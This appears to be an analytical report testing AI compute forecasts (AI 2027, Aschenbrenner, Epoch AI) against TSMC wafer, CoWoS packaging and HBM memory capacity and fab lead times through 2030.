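TSMC doesn't say how long it takes to convert N5 tools. The cleanroom and many of the tools are already in place, so a conversion should take less time than the 9 to 12 months that TSMC allows between moving tools into a new fab and starting production.

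Converting N5 capacity to N3 probably wasn't the main source of N3 growth in 2026. N5 revenue stayed at about $11 billion a quarter while N3 revenue rose by more than $5 billion. If TSMC had moved a large part of its N5 capacity, N5 revenue should have fallen, unless higher prices offset the lost volume. TSMC will be able to convert more tools as Nvidia moves from Blackwell, an N5-family chip, to Rubin. But Chiam and colleagues expect Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026, so Nvidia still needs most of its N5 wafers this year.

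TSMC can process more wafers with the same tools by, for example, reducing the time that tools wait for work or maintenance. Chiam and colleagues expect effective N3 utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026, which is possible because a fab's rated capacity is calculated with a normal amount of lost time. These productivity gains are small and become harder to find as more are made.

TSMC also moves work between nodes. A chip consists of many layers, and only some of them need the newest tools. TSMC can send some N3 layers to fabs that normally run older processes, which frees the N3 tools for the layers that only they can print. This works as long as the older fabs have spare capacity. According to 张, TSMC was still using all three methods in October but also decided to add another N3 fab in Tainan, apparently because it didn't expect the three methods to be enough.

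Phone makers are the only source of extra N3 wafers whose size anyone has published. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up 5% of their N3 wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7. At 25%, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. That 25% is 109,000 wafers, which would raise AI's N3 supply by roughly an eighth on the March model, and by less if total output is higher.

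TSMC can quickly start accelerator wafers in place of phone wafers because the accelerator designs already exist.

Phone makers may not give up that much N3 capacity, however. In March Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by a little over 10%, mainly because memory had become expensive. But N3 is used for expensive phones, and Wei told analysts in April (TSMC) that these were selling well while sales of cheaper ones were weak. TSMC's phone revenue fell by 11% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, then rose by 10% in the third, when N2 was ramping up. Some phone makers are moving to N2, which frees N3 wafers without any fall in phone sales.

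The extra accelerators also need memory. If each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 700,000 of them need about 200 million gigabytes, or about 5% of estimated HBM demand in 2026.

### Packaging by other companies

In March Chiam and colleagues wrote that the CoWoS shortage was easing, but in July Wei said that packaging limited his customers' growth. Both may have been right at the time. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC planned its packaging lines around the N3 shortage, so packaging would have become the bottleneck again if TSMC then made more N3 wafers than planned.

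OSATs can take on some of the packaging work. Press estimates suggest they already have about 40% as much CoWoS-type capacity as TSMC expects to have by the end of 2026. Nvidia, for example, turned to Amkor to package H200 chips for China. Customers can use existing OSAT lines straight away, but a new line needs the same scarce equipment that TSMC is waiting for.

Intel offers an alternative to CoWoS called EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of placing them all on one large interposer. Google and Amazon are adopting it to different degrees, and analysts repeatedly asked Wei about a newer version, EMIB-T. Wei welcomed it in July because TSMC can sell every die that Intel packages. He said he knew about it from the newspapers, so his praise is weak evidence that it works in volume production. In October he still called CoWoS his customers' first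 choice (张).

Neither OSATs nor Intel's packaging lines add a single N3 wafer. They only allow more of the existing wafers to become accelerators.

### Why AI can take over a node only once

AI's share of a node's output determines how much more it can take from other products:

growth in AI output = growth in the node's output × (AI's new share ÷ AI's old share)

AI's share of a node cannot exceed 100%. If the node's total output doesn't grow, the output of AI chips can grow tenfold from a 10% share, but only by a factor of 1.16 (1 ÷ 0.86) from an 86% share.

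| AI's share today | Maximum growth if the node doesn't grow | Maximum growth if the node grows by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 13 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 60% | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 86% | 1.16 times | 1.5 times |
| 100% | No growth | 1.3 times |

*How much AI output from a node can still grow if AI takes over the whole node.*

According to Chiam and colleagues, AI products use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. That shift alone would multiply AI's N3 supply by about 1.4. If total N3 output also grows by 25%, AI's supply in 2027 will be about 1.8 times its 2026 level. With the same 25% growth in 2028, it can reach at most 1.45 times its 2027 level, even if TSMC stops making phone and computer chips on N3. From 2029, AI's supply can grow only as fast as total N3 output, at 25% a year.

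A scenario that extends the growth of 2026 and 2027 into later years therefore counts the same reserve twice. AI designers can grow much faster than the industry only while they are small customers, and the faster they grow, the sooner the reserve runs out. If AI output doubles every year in a node that grows by 35% a year, AI's share rises from 10% to the whole node in just under six years. Starting from 60%, it takes about 16 months.

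AI chip designers can also use other nodes, so AI's share of N3 overstates how close they are to the supply limit. In 2025, accelerators from the four largest US designers used only about a tenth of all wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres. The figures from Chiam and colleagues are not directly comparable with that share, because they cover N3 alone and include processors and network chips.

Third-quarter revenue still gives a rough minimum for AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production in 2026. N2, N3 and N5 together made up 69% of wafer revenue that quarter, and N3 alone made up 33%. If AI took just under 60% of N3 and nothing from the other two, it would have about 28% of the three nodes' combined revenue. Its real share is higher, because Blackwell uses the N5 family. Starting from 28%, AI could grow to at most 3.6 times its size without new capacity, and that would leave no capacity for other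 products at 5 nanometres or below.

AI chips will probably fall well short of that. Phone makers that leave N3 for N2 still need wafers, and AI chip designers also want N2, which AMD already uses for the MI400's compute dies. So some of the N3 capacity that AI gains in 2027 depends on phone makers getting N2 wafers that AI chip designers will soon want. Phone makers' demand for wafers may also recover when memory gets cheaper.

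TSMC said in April that it does not "play favorites" among customers, but Chiam and colleagues say that AI customers get clear priority because their chips are large, need complex packaging and bring in more money. High-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third. That fits their account, but it could also have happened without favouritism if AI customers ordered more.

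### Why TSMC did not order more capacity earlier

Construction times explain much of the shortage in 2026. To have an extra N3 fab in Taiwan running at full output in January 2026, TSMC would have had to start designing it between mid-2021 and mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A fab that it started in mid-2023 would have begun production around the start of 2026 and contributed only part of its full output this year.

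In 2023 and 2024, logic wafers also looked like the least urgent problem. Packaging was the bottleneck, and AI used only a small part of the world's advanced wafers. AI's share could double twice from 10% and still leave 60% for everyone else. TSMC had good reason to expand packaging first and assume that wafers would be available for accelerators when needed.

TSMC can't decide how much to build just by adding up its customers' forecasts, because honest forecasts can total more than the market needs. As Wei put it in July, "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose three chip designers compete for a market that needs 100,000 wafers, and each expects to win half of it. Together they would ask for 150,000 wafers, and if TSMC built for all of them, a third of the capacity would sit idle.

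TSMC therefore checks whether customers will be able to use the chips. Wei said in July that the company looked at the progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks, so that its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American sites, and Wei said the results were good (张). These checks can show that customers will have room for next year's chips, but they are much less informative about 2029, when a fab ordered now would be ramping up. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

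An idle fab is expensive because most of its costs don't depend on how many wafers it makes. A Bank of America analyst noted in April that some tools for N3, which started up in late 2022, will be fully depreciated by 2027, which suggests that TSMC writes off its equipment over about five years. If everything in the 2026 capital budget of about $62 billion stood idle and depreciated at that rate, the cost would be around $12 billion a year, before wages and upkeep. This estimate is somewhat too high because buildings depreciate more slowly than tools.

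The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) gives net profits of $23.9 billion for the third quarter and $14.1 billion for the same quarter of 2025. The idle equipment would cost about 13% of a year's profit at the latest quarter's rate, or 22% at the rate of a year earlier. TSMC could survive that, but a fall in demand large enough to leave the new fabs idle would also leave older ones short of work, so profits would fall at the same time.

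A few large buyers account for a growing share of TSMC's sales. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes eToro analyst Zavier Wong as saying that chipmakers would quickly be affected if these buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or because AI labs developed new models more slowly. Several labs have discussed slowing development in recent weeks.

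### The case that TSMC was too cautious

The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's criticism that TSMC had underestimated demand for years. TSMC's spending supports this criticism. In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, the company announced a plan to invest $100 billion over three years. From 2023 to 2025, the first three years of the AI boom, it spent $101 billion.

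TSMC could have afforded to invest more. At the end of September 2026 it had about $126 billion in cash and securities, twice this year's capital budget, and in the third quarter it invested less than half of the cash from its operations. Its finance chief said in April that revenue should keep growing faster than capital spending if the company does its job well. That rule is sensible for protecting profits, but it means TSMC doesn't let investment run far ahead of sales, which it would have to do to prepare for a sudden rise in demand.

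TSMC's own forecasts have also been too low, even though it visits data centres and knows about its customers' plans. In April it expected 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30%, in July by slightly more than 40% and in October by about 44%.

Caution hurts TSMC less than it hurts its customers, who have so few alternatives that TSMC keeps most of the orders it can't fill. Some business does go to Samsung, which has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though TSMC will make them too. Samsung also makes an AI chip that Nvidia acquired with another business. Analysts have asked on both recent calls whether a long shortage will strengthen TSMC's rivals, and in October Wei said he had no intention of leaving business to others.

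The criticism is weaker for 2026 than for 2027 and 2028. TSMC could hardly have known in 2021 or 2022 how many N3 wafers AI chips would need. But by early 2024 it was doubling its CoWoS capacity for the same AI customers, and a Taiwanese fab that it began to design then could have started production in mid-2026 and added considerably to output in 2027. TSMC seems to have relied too long on shifting wafers from phone chips to AI chips.

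TSMC could also have prepared for higher demand without paying for a whole fab, by building cleanrooms early and ordering most of the tools only when demand was clearer. At SK hynix's M15X, the building accounts for only about a quarter of the planned investment. If the proportion is similar at TSMC, most of the spending could wait. An empty cleanroom would cut the remaining wait for a new fab from about two and a half years to the time needed to get tools, install them and qualify the line. In April a JPMorgan analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would adopt such a strategy. Wei answered that it was speeding up both its cleanrooms and its tool purchases, but he did not promise to build cleanrooms ahead of demand.

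## Testing AI 2027's growth of 2.25 times a year

AI 2027's assumed growth in computing power is consistent with construction times up to the end of 2027. Factories would have to make about 2.8 times as much AI chip area in 2027 as in 2025, and TSMC's packaging lines can probably handle that if they expand as the press expects. Memory production is less certain to keep up. Computing power has so far grown slightly faster than the forecast, even though wafers, which its author expected to remain plentiful, ran short in 2026.

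### How the forecast reaches 2.25

The growth rate comes from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement that the AI Futures Project published with its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. Dean expected the world's compute stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Tenfold growth in 33 months is 2.3 times a year, which he rounds to 2.25.

AI 2027 splits its growth rate of 2.25 times a year into two parts. Chip efficiency, meaning computing power per unit of chip area, grows 1.35 times a year, in line with its past trend. Chip production, measured in area, grows 1.65 times a year. Multiplied together, they give 2.23.

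Dean's 1.65 comes from packaging and memory, which he expected to be the bottlenecks. Capacity for both had grown about 2.5 times in 2024, but TSMC and SK hynix were planning for only about 1.6 times a year from then on. Dean thought they would beat those plans and double capacity every year. He then divided that yearly growth by 1.2, a factor he judged rather than measured, because more complex packages and taller memory stacks lower yields and force changes to the lines. That leaves 1.67, or roughly 1.65.

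| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Compute produced (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Compute stock at year-end (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

*The compute forecast behind AI 2027.*

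Very little of this depends on AI speeding up its own development. Dean puts efficiency at 2.4 in 2027 instead of the trend's 2.2, mostly because he expects AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips. At 2.2, production in 2027 would be 55 million H100-equivalents and the stock would reach 95 million. These figures don't depend on the scenario's later robot factories, so one can test them against ordinary construction times.

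### What companies had to order, and when

For an accelerator to ship at the end of December 2027, its logic wafers must leave the fab by mid-October, and it must enter packaging by early November. Subtracting the lead times from those dates gives the latest date a company could start on a new plant or line.

| New capacity | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab in the United States | 47–50 months | August to November 2023 |
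| Leading-edge fab in Taiwan | 28–31 months | March to June 2025 |
| New packaging plant | 18–24 months | November 2025 to May 2026 |
| Packaging line in an existing building | 10–17 months | June 2026 to January 2027 |

*Latest start for capacity that adds any accelerators by the end of 2027.*

To contribute to production by December 2027, a Taiwanese fab had to be started by about the time AI 2027 was published. A fab that TSMC started then would have contributed almost nothing by that December, because it would only just have begun its ramp-up. To be in production for the whole of 2027, a Taiwanese fab had to be started between June and September 2024. The timing was much the same for new DRAM fabs. At the pace of SK hynix's first Yongin fab, a fab approved in April 2025 would process its first wafers in March 2028.

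So when Dean published, the supply of logic wafers for 2027 already depended on existing fabs, fabs under construction and any spare capacity TSMC could find. TSMC could still add packaging capacity for 2027 because it had another 14 to 21 months to order tools for its existing buildings. The forecast could therefore assume packaging tool orders that nobody had placed yet.

The supply of logic chips looked safe at the time because AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025. At growth of 1.65 times a year and a lead time of 28 to 31 months, companies need 2.2 to 2.6 times the capacity already installed for AI on order, which was roughly a quarter of the world's advanced capacity. Wafers used by other customers could cover much of that, but packaging had no such reserve.

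### The packaging check

Dean forecasts that total chip area will grow by a factor of 2.8 between 2025 and 2027, from the equivalent of 9 million H100-sized chips to 25 million. Packaging lines processed about 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, so they would have to process about 1.79 million in 2027 if each wafer still carries the same logic area.

| Capacity at end of 2026 (wafers a month) | Output in 2026 | Output in 2027 | Growth from 2025 to 2027 | Capacity needed at end of 2027 (wafers a month) |
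|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.02 million | 1.80 million | 2.8 times | 199,000 |
| 130,000 | 1.20 million | 1.98 million | 3.1 times | 169,000 |

*CoWoS output if capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and grows steadily within each year. The last column gives the capacity at which output would grow by exactly 2.8 times.*

With the lower estimate for 2026, packaging capacity grows just fast enough for the forecast. With the higher estimate, TSMC could miss the 2027 figure by 30,000 wafers a month and still have enough capacity.

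This result depends heavily on press estimates, and the 200,000 for 2027 is only market talk. If capacity were 100,000 at the end of 2026 and grew by 60% in 2027, output would be 2.4 times that of 2025, about 13% short. TSMC's own figure for average growth, more than 80% a year, supports the higher path, but it can't be converted into a number of wafers.

The factor of 1.2 matters more than any of these differences. If the usable chip area per wafer really fell by a factor of 1.2 every year, wafer output would have to grow fourfold in two years, and even the higher press estimates would be about a quarter too low. Dean's raw annual doubling of capacity would take TSMC from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 300,000 at the end of 2027, 50% more than the press expects.

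The loss is probably much smaller than that. If every package grew from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles, the round wafer would waste about 14% more of its usable area, which is a factor of 1.08 a year if the change takes two years. In Epoch AI's model, yields of CoWoS-L, the version used for Blackwell, improved through 2025, which would reduce the loss. With a loss factor of 1.08 a year, the press estimates allow chip area to grow 2.4 to 2.6 times, still slightly below 2.8. Packaging by OSATs and Intel could close that gap.

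### The memory check

Nobody publishes how many gigabytes of HBM the industry makes, so the memory check is much rougher. The HBM market nearly doubled in dollar terms in 2025, to $35 billion, in line with Dean's forecast.

Dividing the $35 billion value of the HBM made in 2025 by a price per gigabyte gives an estimate of its volume. Epoch AI uses $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2e, an older generation, which implies 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes. The SemiAnalysis figures for 2026 imply demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes, so supply would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 if memory makers met it in full. Newer memory probably cost more per gigabyte, in which case the industry made fewer gigabytes in 2025 and the growth rate is higher. But demand exceeds supply, so memory makers would deliver less than 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, which lowers the estimate.

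If memory per unit of chip area stayed constant, HBM supply would have to grow 2.8 times from 2025 to 2027. After growth of 1.5 to 1.9 times in 2026, it would need to grow another 1.5 to 1.9 times in 2027. These figures count finished memory, so they already include Dean's factor of 1.2 for harder manufacturing. In practice the requirement is somewhat higher, because many of the Nvidia chips sold in 2025 were B200s with 192 gigabytes of memory or older chips with less, while the B300 and Rubin have 288.

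SK hynix's forecast of 33% growth a year would multiply supply by only 1.8 in two years, far too little for the growth AI 2027 assumes. But the forecast is an average up to 2030, and growth should be faster at the start. M15X and the first Yongin fab add output in 2027, and memory makers can still convert some DRAM lines.

Growth of 1.5 times in 2027 therefore seems feasible, while growth of 1.9 times would use up most of the capacity that the industry could convert. Designers can also build more chips from the same supply of memory by choosing 8-layer stacks. The H100-equivalent measures only processing speed, so a chip with a third less memory still counts in full towards the 100 million. The industry could therefore reach Dean's total with accelerators that are less useful than the ones he had in mind.

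### Why wafers ran short anyway

Dean thought it "very unlikely" that wafers would limit AI chip production over the next three years. In 2023, accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 capacity, and those lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027, without counting any new fabs.

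That ceiling was reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US chip designers accounted for 7.1% of advanced logic wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. Doubling twice from 10% would give 40% of the 2025 total in 2027. If AI's chip area instead grows 2.8 times by 2027, as in the forecast, it would take 28% of the 2025 total. Its share of actual 2027 output would be smaller, because TSMC is adding fabs.

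Yet N3 wafers ran short in 2026. That is compatible with a modest AI share of N3 and N5 combined, which Dean averaged, because customers can't freely swap one node for the other. SemiAnalysis's 86% for 2027 doesn't directly contradict Dean's 40%, because it covers N3 alone and includes server processors and network chips, which Dean leaves out. TSMC sold roughly equal numbers of N3 and N5 wafers in the third quarter of 2026. If that were still true in 2027, 86% of N3 would be about 43% of the two nodes together, even if AI used no N5 wafers. AI will therefore probably pass 40% when server processors and network chips are included.

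The idle capacity also disappeared, and AI accelerators took little of it. Epoch AI's estimates of wafer output and AI's share of it imply that world output of N3 and N5 wafers rose by about 1.3 million between 2024 and 2025, while the four designers' use rose by about 200,000. Other products took the other 85% of the increase. Some of those products were other chips for AI servers, and rising wafer prices may inflate the total. Even so, Dean's estimate did not account for how quickly demand for other products could grow.

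The N3 shortage makes his 2027 figure harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. His chip area grows by a factor of 1.56 from 2026 to 2027. AI's N3 supply could grow by a factor of about 1.8 if total N3 output rises by 25% and AI's share reaches 86%. If N3 provides two thirds of AI's chip area in 2026 and AI's use of N5 stays flat, total area would then grow by a factor of about 1.5, very close to the 1.56 he needs. It would grow by less if some of the new N3 capacity comes from converting Nvidia's N5 lines.

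### What has happened since April 2025

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its speed in 8-bit calculations. Dean multiplies speed by the number of bits, which normally gives the same ratio, so the two sets of figures are comparable.

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute produced or sold in 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million |
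| Stock in March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million |
| Compute produced or sold in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 16 to 20 million |

*Forecast and estimated computing power, in H100-equivalents. The estimates for 2024 and March 2025 are sums of Epoch AI's figures for individual chips.*

The range for the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but data centres had only about 16 million in operation if installation takes three months. Dean's 18 million is in the middle. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for only about 3% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025, so the pace depends almost entirely on other designers' chips.

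In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown by 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This is much higher than Dean's 2.25, but it doesn't show that his rate was far too low. Epoch AI fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter, not to the total stock, and the period includes the surge that followed ChatGPT. In 2023, quarterly sales grew about sixfold from a very low level.

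Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You separated the two periods in an update of 29 October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The 2.5 figure is the fairest one to compare with Dean's forecast, in which yearly production grows by 2.2 to 2.4 times. His rate was also close to an older trend reported by Epoch AI, in which the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019.

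### How the stock outgrew the factories

The compute stock roughly tripled in 2025, although no part of the supply chain tripled its output.

| Quantity | Growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| N3 and N5 wafers for all customers | 1.5 times |
| CoWoS wafers | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| HBM market, in dollars | 1.9 times |
| Advanced wafers for the four largest AI designers | 2.2 times |
| Computing power sold | 2.5 to 2.7 times |
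| Compute stock at year-end | About 3 times |

*Growth at different points between the factory and the stock, from Epoch AI's estimates.*

Three things account for the difference. AI chip designers increased their share of advanced wafers, so their supply grew by a factor of 2.2 while the total supply grew by 1.5. Each wafer also carried more computing power, because Blackwell replaced older chips. Finally, designers had sold only about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, so another 13 million in 2025 nearly tripled the stock.

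Without new plants, only the efficiency gains can continue for long. AI's share of the wafers can rise only so far, and adding another 13 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would increase the stock by only 65%, because the stock would already be much larger.

Dean's total growth rate was right for 2025, but the two factors behind it differed from his estimates. Wafer use by AI designers grew faster than his 1.65 times, while computing power per wafer rose by only 1.15 to 1.25 times, less than his 1.35. Part of the difference comes from unsold chips, which used up wafers but did not count as sales. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year.

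### What the forecast still needs

Because 2025 turned out better than forecast, the remaining growth required is a little lower. The stock has to grow 2.24 times a year to get from 20 million to 100 million H100-equivalents in two years, or 2.5 times a year if the starting point is the 16 million in operation. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected growth in 2026 to be similar to the tripling of 2025, based on investment plans, though a footnote gives a wider range of two to three times. A headline of 18 November in Epoch AI's list puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

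Yearly production needs to grow even less than the stock. If production doubles each year from 13 million, designers sell 26 million in 2026 and 52 million in 2027, and cumulative sales reach 98 million. If production grew 2.5 times a year, as it has recently, cumulative sales would reach about 134 million. At 1.8 times a year, they would reach about 86 million.

The chip area this takes depends on how soon better chips replace Blackwell. Epoch AI counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s, but by Dean's figures it has twice the chip area, so it performs only about 1.26 times as well as an H100 per unit of area. The B300 is no better by this measure. Dean's average for 2026 is 1.64, which looks too high, because SemiAnalysis expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin this year and Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

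| Average performance per unit of area in 2027 (H100 = 1) | Chip area needed in 2027 (millions of H100-sized chips) | Growth in chip area from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4, as in the forecast | 22 | 2.1 times |
| 2.0 | 27 | 2.5 times |
| 1.64 | 33 | 3.1 times |

*Chip area needed to bring cumulative sales to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The calculation assumes an average performance of 1.22 in 2025, as Dean does.*

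If Rubin and its rivals make up most of production in 2027 and perform as Dean projected, chip area needs to grow by much less than 2.8 times, and there is more than enough packaging and memory capacity. If the new generation arrives a year late, packaging would have to match the highest press estimate with no waste, and memory would probably fall short. A new chip can quickly change the total computing power shipped. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, to 2 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI). That is half of what all designers sold in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the gain per chip probably comes from extra silicon, which uses factory capacity.

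Growth has not been limited by a lack of money. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, while Epoch AI wrote in May that AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion this year.

### The slowdown after 2027

Dean wrote that limits on wafer production would slow the growth of chip production after 2027, from 1.65 times a year to around 1.25 times.

His own figures don't require such a sudden change. If AI used 40% of N5 and N3 capacity at the end of 2027 and that capacity grew by 15% a year, as he assumed, AI chip production could keep growing by 1.65 times a year until about the middle of 2030, when it would use all of that capacity. Growth would have to slow earlier only if other customers kept their wafers, and he doesn't discuss how many they would give up.

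The timing nevertheless looks right, because N3 is filling up much sooner than he expected. With 25% growth in total N3 output, AI's N3 supply can grow at most 1.45 times in 2028. The press estimates put CoWoS growth at about 1.4 times that year, and SK hynix's long-term forecast for HBM is 1.33 times. Companies' commitments so far fit growth of 1.25 to 1.45 times in 2028, and Dean's figure is at the cautious end of that range. TSMC can still order more packaging tools for 2028, but a Taiwanese fab started in January 2027 would not begin volume production until mid-2029.

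The published forecast still uses its April 2025 figures, and others have built on them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario, draws heavily on Dean's work for its projections to 2031. Anyone who extends his numbers should apply the slower growth rate to production and calculate the stock from that. If chip area grows by 1.25 times a year and efficiency by 1.35, yearly production grows by 1.69 times. With 60 million H100-equivalents produced in 2027 and a stock of 100 million, the stock still doubles in 2028, then grows by 1.85 times in 2029 and 1.78 times in 2030. The slowdown in production therefore takes several years to show up fully in the stock.

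## Testing scenarios that reach 2030

Two projections from 2024, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Epoch AI, require roughly as many AI chips in 2030 as factories could make if chip area grows by a factor of 1.25 to 1.45 a year after 2027. So far, companies have committed to that pace only for 2028. To maintain it until 2030, they have to start building more logic and memory fabs, most of them before the middle of 2028. Some newer projections, stated in gigawatts, require more than anyone can build in time.

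### Aschenbrenner's clusters and wafers

Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* describes how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of the decade. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projects the growth of the clusters on which companies train their largest models from the past growth of training compute, about half an order of magnitude (3.2 times) a year.

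| Year | Largest training cluster (H100-equivalents) | AI chips shipped in the year (H100-equivalents) | Wafers for AI, compared with TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 5–10 million | 5–10% |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of millions | 25% |
| 2028 | 10 million | 100 million | 100% |
| 2030 | 100 million | Many hundreds of millions | 400% |

*Aschenbrenner's projections, which he calls rough back-of-the-envelope calculations.*

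Aschenbrenner expects total investment to grow only about twofold a year and the largest cluster to take a rising share of the world's chips. If that share stayed constant instead, total computing power would have to grow 3.2-fold a year, as fast as the largest cluster. With efficiency gains of 1.35-fold a year, factories would then have to increase chip area 2.3-fold a year.

His wafer figures also double every year, but they are probably too high. He counts 35 H100s per wafer and puts TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity at 250,000 wafers a month, enough for 105 million H100s a year. This is apparently why he equates 100 million H100-equivalents with 100% of capacity in 2028. The conversion leaves out improvements in performance per unit of area. If that performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, a wafer in 2030 provides about six times as much computing power as one in 2024, and AI needs about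 two thirds of TSMC's 2024 capacity in 2030 instead of four times that capacity.

Shipments are therefore the better figure to test. Four times 105 million gives 420 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which fits "many hundreds of millions". Designers sold about 13 million in 2025, so production has to double every year to reach that total, and chip area has to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

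Aschenbrenner thought TSMC would need "dozens" of new Gigafabs, each making 100,000 wafers a month and costing about $20 billion. His own wafer figures imply fewer. Four times 250,000 wafers a month is the output of ten such fabs, or 16 including the 7-nanometre capacity he counts elsewhere.

### Epoch AI's estimate of chip supply

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* starts from the suppliers' plans and estimates how large a training run they would allow. It projects that GPU die production will grow by 30 to 100% a year. Because the dies are of a fixed size, total chip area would grow at the same rate, by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year.

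The range follows expected growth in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the two parts of the supply chain that Epoch AI expected to be the bottlenecks. TSMC planned to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts for HBM growth were 45 to 60% a year. Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer output to grow more slowly, by 5 to 20% a year, with about a fifth of the wafers going to data-centre GPUs. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%. If the same ratio held, raising spending by 50% a year would expand capacity by only 27% a year.

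In Epoch AI's median case, one lab could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The world stock would have to be larger, because competitors would also own chips and the lab would use some of its own to serve customers. If the lab owns 20% of all chips and trains on 80% of those, the world stock would be 625 million. Continuing the trend in training compute would require far fewer chips, almost 20 million for a single run.

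Since 2024, supply has grown faster than most of these assumptions. CoWoS capacity rose by almost 90% in 2025, and TSMC's combined N3 and N5 output rose by about half. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, as the study assumes, then chip area grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, near the top of the study's range. GPUs are also coming to dominate TSMC's N3 process, a possibility the study mentioned for the newest processes but left out of its main projection.

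### What factories could make by 2030

If sales double in both 2026 and 2027, they reach 52 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and cumulative sales reach 98 million. The next table continues from there with efficiency gains of 1.35 times a year and counts no retired chips.

| In 2030 | Projection | Chip area grows 1.25 times a year | Chip area grows 1.45 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in the year | About 420 million (Aschenbrenner) | 250 million | 390 million |
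| Compute stock | About 625 million (Epoch AI, median) | 580 million | 790 million |
| Share of the stock in a cluster of 100 million | Not stated | 17% | 13% |

*H100-equivalents in 2030 if the growth in chip area continues every year after 2027.*

The production Aschenbrenner expects is slightly out of reach even at the faster rate, while Epoch AI's median falls between the two rates. Both results depend on how fast computing power per wafer grows, and in 2025 it grew by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.25. If it grew by a factor of 1.2 a year after 2027, the stock would reach 470 million to 620 million, and production in 2030 would be 175 million to 275 million, well below what Aschenbrenner expects.

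Supplying a scenario's largest cluster is easier than reaching its total chip production. A cluster of 1 million chips would hold about 2% of the world's chips at the end of 2026, one of 10 million about 5% in 2028, and one of 100 million 13 to 17% in 2030. A cluster can grow faster than chip production if its owner buys a larger share of the output, as AI chip designers did with TSMC's wafers.

The cluster can't keep outgrowing the total stock of GPUs for long after 2030. Epoch AI estimates that a single lab has recently owned 10 to 40% of all data-centre GPUs. If 40% is the limit, and the stock grows 1.75-fold a year while the cluster grows 3.2-fold, the cluster's share rises from 17% to 40% in about a year and a half. After that, the cluster can grow only as fast as the stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes the same point about the leading labs together, which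 could keep growing at the same rate after their share stops rising only if the whole buildout accelerated.

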